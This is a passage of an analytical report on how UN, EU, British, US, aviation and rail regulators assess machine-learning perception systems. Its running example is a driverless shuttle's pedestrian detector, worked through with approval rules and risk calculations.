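On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It adopted them as two parallel instruments because its members belong to two treaties. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States.

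Regulation No. 185 should take effect on about 30 January 2027, according to the treaty notification (United Nations, 2026). The United Nations sent the draft to the parties on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted, and takes effect the same day, unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which does not match the notification for Regulation No. 185.

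The GTR has no equivalent date when it starts to bind manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the vote establishes the GTR, and each party is then expected to begin incorporating some or all of it into national law. A party that decides it can't must explain why in writing. Countries may also go further than the GTR. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements.

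Mutual recognition matters more for these rules than for a rule about headlamps, because approval depends so much on judgement. In a January session summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to authorities receiving another country's approvals. The British representative answered that they applied only to authorities granting approvals. A country could therefore have to accept a judgement about the shuttle's detector that its own officials lack the expertise to check.

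### What an authority examines under the UN rules

The draft requires the vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, quotes the requirement that bears most directly on the shuttle's detector, which is that the system shall "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. The draft gives no distance, delay or miss rate for this requirement, and no other quantitative performance requirement.

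Even the meaning of "relevant" can be disputed. In May, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the other experts noted that the draft already listed animals' behaviour in as much detail as pedestrians' and cyclists'. Some asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision. If this definition changes, the shuttle's makers might have to label a new class of object in every training image.

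Since there are no fixed pass marks, the authority examines how the manufacturer reached its conclusion. It audits the safety management system, the processes the company uses to find and control risks from development to the end of service. For the shuttle, auditors might ask who can stop the release of a retrained detector and what happens when someone finds wrong labels in the test data. A company that can't answer these questions probably doesn't know how good its detector is, although even a good process doesn't guarantee a good detector.

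The authority then assesses the tests. Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that their simulation is credible. A useful check for the shuttle would be to recreate 10,000 recorded encounters in the simulator. If the detector misses 12 people in the recordings but only three in the simulated versions, simulation understates the misses by three-quarters, and a low miss rate in simulation is not good evidence of a low miss rate on the road.

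The safety case brings this evidence together. The authority can ask for demonstrations or more tests, and may run its own, but the draft GTR left these confirmatory tests "at the option of the Contracting Party". An authority could therefore approve the shuttle without running its own test with a dummy.

The rules rely on monitoring to catch problems not found in earlier stages. Manufacturers must report critical occurrences promptly and wider trends periodically, and vehicles must record safety-related data. In the wheelchair example, the fleet would fail to detect about nine people a year and hit about four of them. There is a 67% chance of at least one such collision in the first three months, so monitoring would probably reveal the weakness quickly, but only through an injury. If the town started with ten shuttles, fewer people would get hurt, but the chance of at least one collision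 would be only 35% over the whole first year.

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA calls the rules a beginning and expects operational experience to be the true test. That is realistic, given how little anyone can prove before deployment, but it makes the quality of the monitoring as important as the quality of the approval.

Monitoring would do less harm if it could rely on warning signs. At an October meeting, the European Commission presented research on such indicators, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in recordings of American drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision did so with a score of 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Like extrapolation from near misses, these indicators are of little use for pedestrians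 the detector never finds.

### Guidance that arrives after the rule

Much of the practical meaning of the UN rules depends on a separate guidance document. WP.29 received a version dated 13 November 2026 for its session of 16–20 November. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the formal version is due for possible adoption in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 should therefore take effect more than a month before its guidance is final.

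A proposed passage in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, using a model of a reference driver, a set of expected behaviours or both, and no approach is presumed better than another. This flexibility is sensible while research continues. But one manufacturer could use a model driver that takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, like the one in UN Regulation 157, while another uses one that takes no time, and both could claim to meet the same standard.

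In September, the United Kingdom submitted a list of inconsistencies in Regulation No. 185, including requirements that no assessment provision covers and assessment provisions without a corresponding requirement. It asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. Until the parties settle this, two authorities could examine different things for the same requirement.

In October, Japan raised a more basic problem with "end-to-end" driving systems, which use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. It noted that it is hard to see how these systems decide, to reproduce their behaviour or to find the cause of an accident. Such a system may produce no object list, so an authority couldn't check how often pedestrians are missing from one. The careful-driver standard would still apply, because an examiner can judge what the vehicle does. Requirements on perception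 would have to change, for example to testing whether the vehicle slows for a person visible to its cameras.

The parties are also considering whether to let suppliers obtain approval for an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. British officials listed advantages, including fewer repeated assessments, and difficulties, including withheld information and unclear legal responsibility. The shuttle example suggests another difficulty. A detector that reports people at 13 metres is adequate for a shuttle that stops in 12.9 metres but not for a heavier one that needs 16, so a separate approval would have to state which vehicles it covers.

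The same problem arises when the makers retrain the network. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage their AI, including its data and changes to it, partly to avoid a new approval for each model update. This would let fixes reach cars sooner. But Waymo's school-bus failures followed an update, so the audit would need to check that the company retests familiar situations before each release.

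A successor working group is due to hold its first session in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026. Its agenda includes careful-driver assessments and end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's mandate provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts by January 2029.

### Two answers to the American regulator

The United States helped write the GTR, but American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the law requires federal safety standards to be objective. NHTSA asked for comments on the draft in January 2026. The carmakers' association and a well-known American consumer organisation both replied on 23 February and agreed on a surprising amount.

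The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles. It supported ratifying the GTR but objected that the careful-driver standard has no objective criteria and doesn't specify how a manufacturer would demonstrate equivalence. Consumer Reports (2026) likewise said that comparison with a human is insufficient by itself, and wanted criteria that manufacturers could certify against and NHTSA could check.

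They disagree about what to do in the meantime. The Alliance would rely on the "absence of unreasonable risk" until researchers have developed measurable criteria. This is a weak remedy for vagueness, because unreasonable risk is no easier to measure than careful driving. The Alliance's objection to the rule that a vehicle's driving "shall not cause" collisions is stronger. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 5 metres ahead, the shuttle can't stop in time however good its detector is. Whether it "caused" the collision then depends on whether it should have been driving more slowly past the van, and the rule sets no standard for that.

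The Alliance also complained that the draft requires manufacturers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without specifying how many are enough. It described the result as an infinite test space. It also considered the rules on simulation too prescriptive, because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. These positions are compatible because the carmakers want to know how much testing is enough and to be free to choose how they do it. But no one knows how much is enough for a pedestrian detector, which is why the UN's negotiators turned to examining the process.

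Consumer Reports was more worried about who would check the safety cases. It warned that without independent evaluation they could become "unreviewed self-attestations", and suggested that NHTSA or independent experts assess them. The Alliance had already argued that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth proposed in the draft, and that review before deployment amounts to type approval. It preferred audits of documents, with NHTSA concentrating on vehicles already in service. If the Alliance is right about capacity, the countries that will grant approvals under Regulation No. 185 also face a serious problem.

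Lawyers who sue a manufacturer can demand its internal documents, and the Alliance wants protection against courts treating safety analyses as admissions. A safety case is most useful when it records doubts, such as the evidence including only 12 approaches to wheelchair users, but a company that expects such a doubt to be used against it in court may leave it out. Full protection, however, would deprive an injured wheelchair user of the best evidence that the manufacturer knew of this weakness. One compromise would give the regulator the complete safety case and penalise omissions more heavily than admitted doubts.

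On monitoring, Consumer Reports asked for the miles driven as well as the crashes, and for reports to state whether the vehicle had left its ODD or used remote assistance. The Alliance thought the draft's reporting thresholds were too broad. An injury could count if someone sought medical attention, which might include going to a pharmacy for a plaster. The broader threshold is better for learning about a detector, because a failure to detect a person is the same weakness whether the shuttle brushes their sleeve or kills them.

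Consumer Reports also cited its December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, in which 59% strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would. This test is the closest the public debate has come to a requirement on perception. The Alliance suggested that the government's New Car Assessment Program, which rates new cars for buyers, could provide a threshold test, so a vision test might find support on both sides.

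Such a test could rule out poor detectors with few trials, but it couldn't establish a very low miss rate. If the shuttle detects 300 wheelchair users in a row, the examiner can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. The detector in the opening example, which misses one in 1,000, would pass this test 74% of the time.

For now, manufacturers in the United States decide whether to deploy. Sidley expects the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA began a year-long consultation on updating its voluntary guidance. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases, testing and data reporting.

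### Scenarios and formulas in the EU

The EU's regulation on driverless vehicles contains more that an authority can measure. The European Commission explains that the assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" for each use, and the regulation sets parameters for them. Many depend on time to collision, which for a vehicle approaching someone's path is

time to collision = distance to the path / speed.

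An authority can compare this with what the vehicle physically needs. At 8.3 m/s, with half a second's delay and braking at 4 m/s², the shuttle needs

8.3 / (2 × 4) + 0.5 ≈ 1.5 seconds.

If a scenario requires the vehicle to avoid a pedestrian who becomes visible 2 seconds before impact, the detector has half a second, or five camera images, to find her. A scenario for the whole vehicle therefore implies a deadline for the network, although the regulation does not specify one.

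The regulation's definition of operational safety also explicitly covers hazards from false or missed detections, and from fog, rain, shadows and sunlight, when nothing in the vehicle has failed. In the application, the manufacturer must describe its sensors, its choice of normal, critical and failure scenarios, its acceptance criteria and how it has shown that the vehicle meets them. The 10⁻⁷ figure in the footnote is one possible criterion. The authority or a technical service assesses the application material and tests a sample of situations.

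Testing a sample of chosen situations can show that the detector works in them, but the manufacturer's documents have to support the claim about rare situations. The EU procedure is therefore closer to the UN's than its formulas suggest. The practical difference is that a shuttle with a convincing safety case can still fail an EU scenario test.

The March 2026 rules for automated valet parking go furthest towards testing what the system can detect. They introduce the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. Testers place this object in places such as behind a curve, in a parking space and at the top and bottom of ramps, and the car has to stop for it. The system must also avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, with none of the exceptions that apply to faster driving.

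That absolute rule is realistic because parking is slow. The limit is 30 km/h, and the manufacturer has to choose a suitable lower speed where conditions in the car park require it. Suppose a car that brakes like the shuttle can detect obstacles only 5 metres ahead on a curve. It can stop within that distance from about 16 km/h, so the manufacturer can comply by lowering the car's speed instead of improving the detector.

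The manufacturer specifies the smallest relevant object, which is a weakness in the procedure. A manufacturer whose detector can't find a crawling baby could declare a standing toddler as the smallest object and pass every test. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand additional scenarios, so it could refuse a declaration that leaves out children who may be in the car park. It should also repeat the tests, because eight placements without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the system fails in fewer than about 31% of such situations.

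Britain intends to add a second stage. According to the government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation*, type approval will examine vehicles and their manufacturers' processes and culture against the UN regulation. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, expects type approval to be part of the separate regime of authorisation, licensing and monitoring under the Automated Vehicles Act. Ministers can then ask whether a technically approved shuttle meets the national safety principles on British streets.

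### Aviation: assurance in place of a failure rate

Aviation allows some failures only once in a billion flight hours, but certifying bodies have never asked programmers to prove that figure for their code. A programming error is either present or not, and does not develop at a measurable rate as wear in a pump does. Under the software standard DO-178C, developers instead follow a process that is stricter when an error would have worse consequences. At the strictest level, they must trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests have exercised its logic thoroughly.

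A neural network can formally comply with this process while giving little assurance. The program that runs it is short, mostly multiplication and addition, and easy to test. But the network's behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can trace any of them to a requirement such as "find the runway".

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for pilots, published *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* in 2020. Its example is a network that finds a runway in camera images to guide a landing. The report proposes "learning assurance", which adds checks on the data, the training and the trained model to the usual development process. Developers must then verify the network again on the aircraft's own computer, because converting it to run there can change its output. A second report, in 2021,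 extended the work to a network that spots other aircraft.

The certifying body would therefore ask whether the images represent the airports, weather and light in which the system will operate, and whether performance on them should carry over to new approaches. AMLAS raises much the same questions for a car. But a runway is an easier subject than a pedestrian. It has standard markings, it doesn't move, and its position and size are in a database that the aircraft can use to check the network's output.

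Checks like this are how a tradition built on 10⁻⁹ can use a network that can't reach it alone. Suppose the network gives a dangerously wrong position in one landing in 10,000, a comparison with satellite navigation overlooks one such error in 1,000, and the pilot overlooks one in 100 of those that remain. If the three are independent, a dangerous error gets through in

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹

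of landings. Fog could undermine the calculation, because it hides the runway from both the camera and the pilot. An operator could respond by allowing camera guidance only in good visibility, which is a restriction on the operating environment.

The pilot contributes a factor of 100 to this result, and the driverless shuttle has no equivalent. EASA's guidance has followed the same logic. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation.

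### Rail: a tolerable hazard rate for obstacle detection

Driverless metros have run for decades mostly without learned obstacle detection, because fences, tunnels and platform doors keep people off the track. On open lines, a driver watches for obstacles, and a driverless train needs another way to detect them. Matching the driver may be a modest target. A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 metres to stop, so even an attentive driver hits many of the obstacles they see.

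Railway engineers usually work with a tolerable hazard rate, an estimate of how often a function may fail dangerously, and assign the function one of four safety integrity levels. Level 3 corresponds to a rate between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. In the EU, an independent assessment body checks the risk assessment for a significant change. The railway may justify the change by established codes of practice, by comparison with a similar system or by an explicit estimate of risk. Learned obstacle detection has few such codes or comparable systems, so the explicit estimate matters most.

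Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska made such an estimate in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023). "GoA 4" means that the train runs without staff on board. They began with single detection channels, paired them into modules and combined three independent modules through a voter. They found that the resulting hazard rate could be acceptable for low-speed freight trains in particular settings. In a companion report the same year, Peleska and other colleagues concluded that combined detectors could meet the rate for level 3. They estimated a network's remaining error probability by dividing its possible inputs into classes and testing each class statistically.

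These results rest on independence, as the shuttle's two channels did. Suppose that an obstacle appears once in 100 hours and each of three modules misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent and the train stops when any module reports an obstacle, it misses all three warnings at a rate of

0.01 × 0.001³ = 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

If 1% of each module's misses have a cause that makes all three miss, the rate rises to about 10⁻⁷, just outside level 3. An assessor should therefore spend less time on each module's accuracy than on causes that could make them all fail together, such as snow on the front of the train.

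Rail has two advantages over the street. The track fixes where the train will go, so the detector has a much smaller area to cover. The operator also controls the speed on every section, so the assessor can require a low speed wherever the detector's range is shorter than the braking distance.

### One detector in six regimes

The table uses a camera-based detector as the example for each regime. The detector finds pedestrians for the shuttle on the road. The same kind of network finds a runway in aviation and an obstacle on the track in rail.

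| Regime | Target | Main evidence | Who judges | What is monitored afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | As safe as a competent and careful driver, with no unreasonable risk | Safety management audit, credible tests and a safety case | The approval authority that grants the approval; other parties recognise it | Critical occurrences, safety trends and recorded vehicle data |
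| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No more risk than comparable manual driving, under a criterion that the manufacturer defines | Scenario tests with set parameters, plus the manufacturer's safety documents | A national approval authority or its technical service | Safety data that the manufacturer reports from service |
| Great Britain | Careful and competent driving, and safer roads overall | Type approval, then evidence on the safety principles | The approval authority, then ministers | The conduct of vehicles in use and the fleet's yearly performance |
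| United States | Existing vehicle standards and no unreasonable risk; no federal standard for the detector | The manufacturer's own certification and any voluntary safety case | The manufacturer before deployment; NHTSA if a defect appears | Reported crashes and possible defects |
| Aviation (EASA's approach) | A system failure rate that depends on severity, with learning assurance for the network | Representative data, checks on training and on the installed network, and independent safeguards | EASA | Failures and incidents in service |
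| Rail | A tolerable hazard rate for obstacle detection | A risk model, statistical tests and an argument that channels fail independently | An independent assessment body and the authority that authorises the train | Hazards on the operator's register and whether the assumptions still hold |
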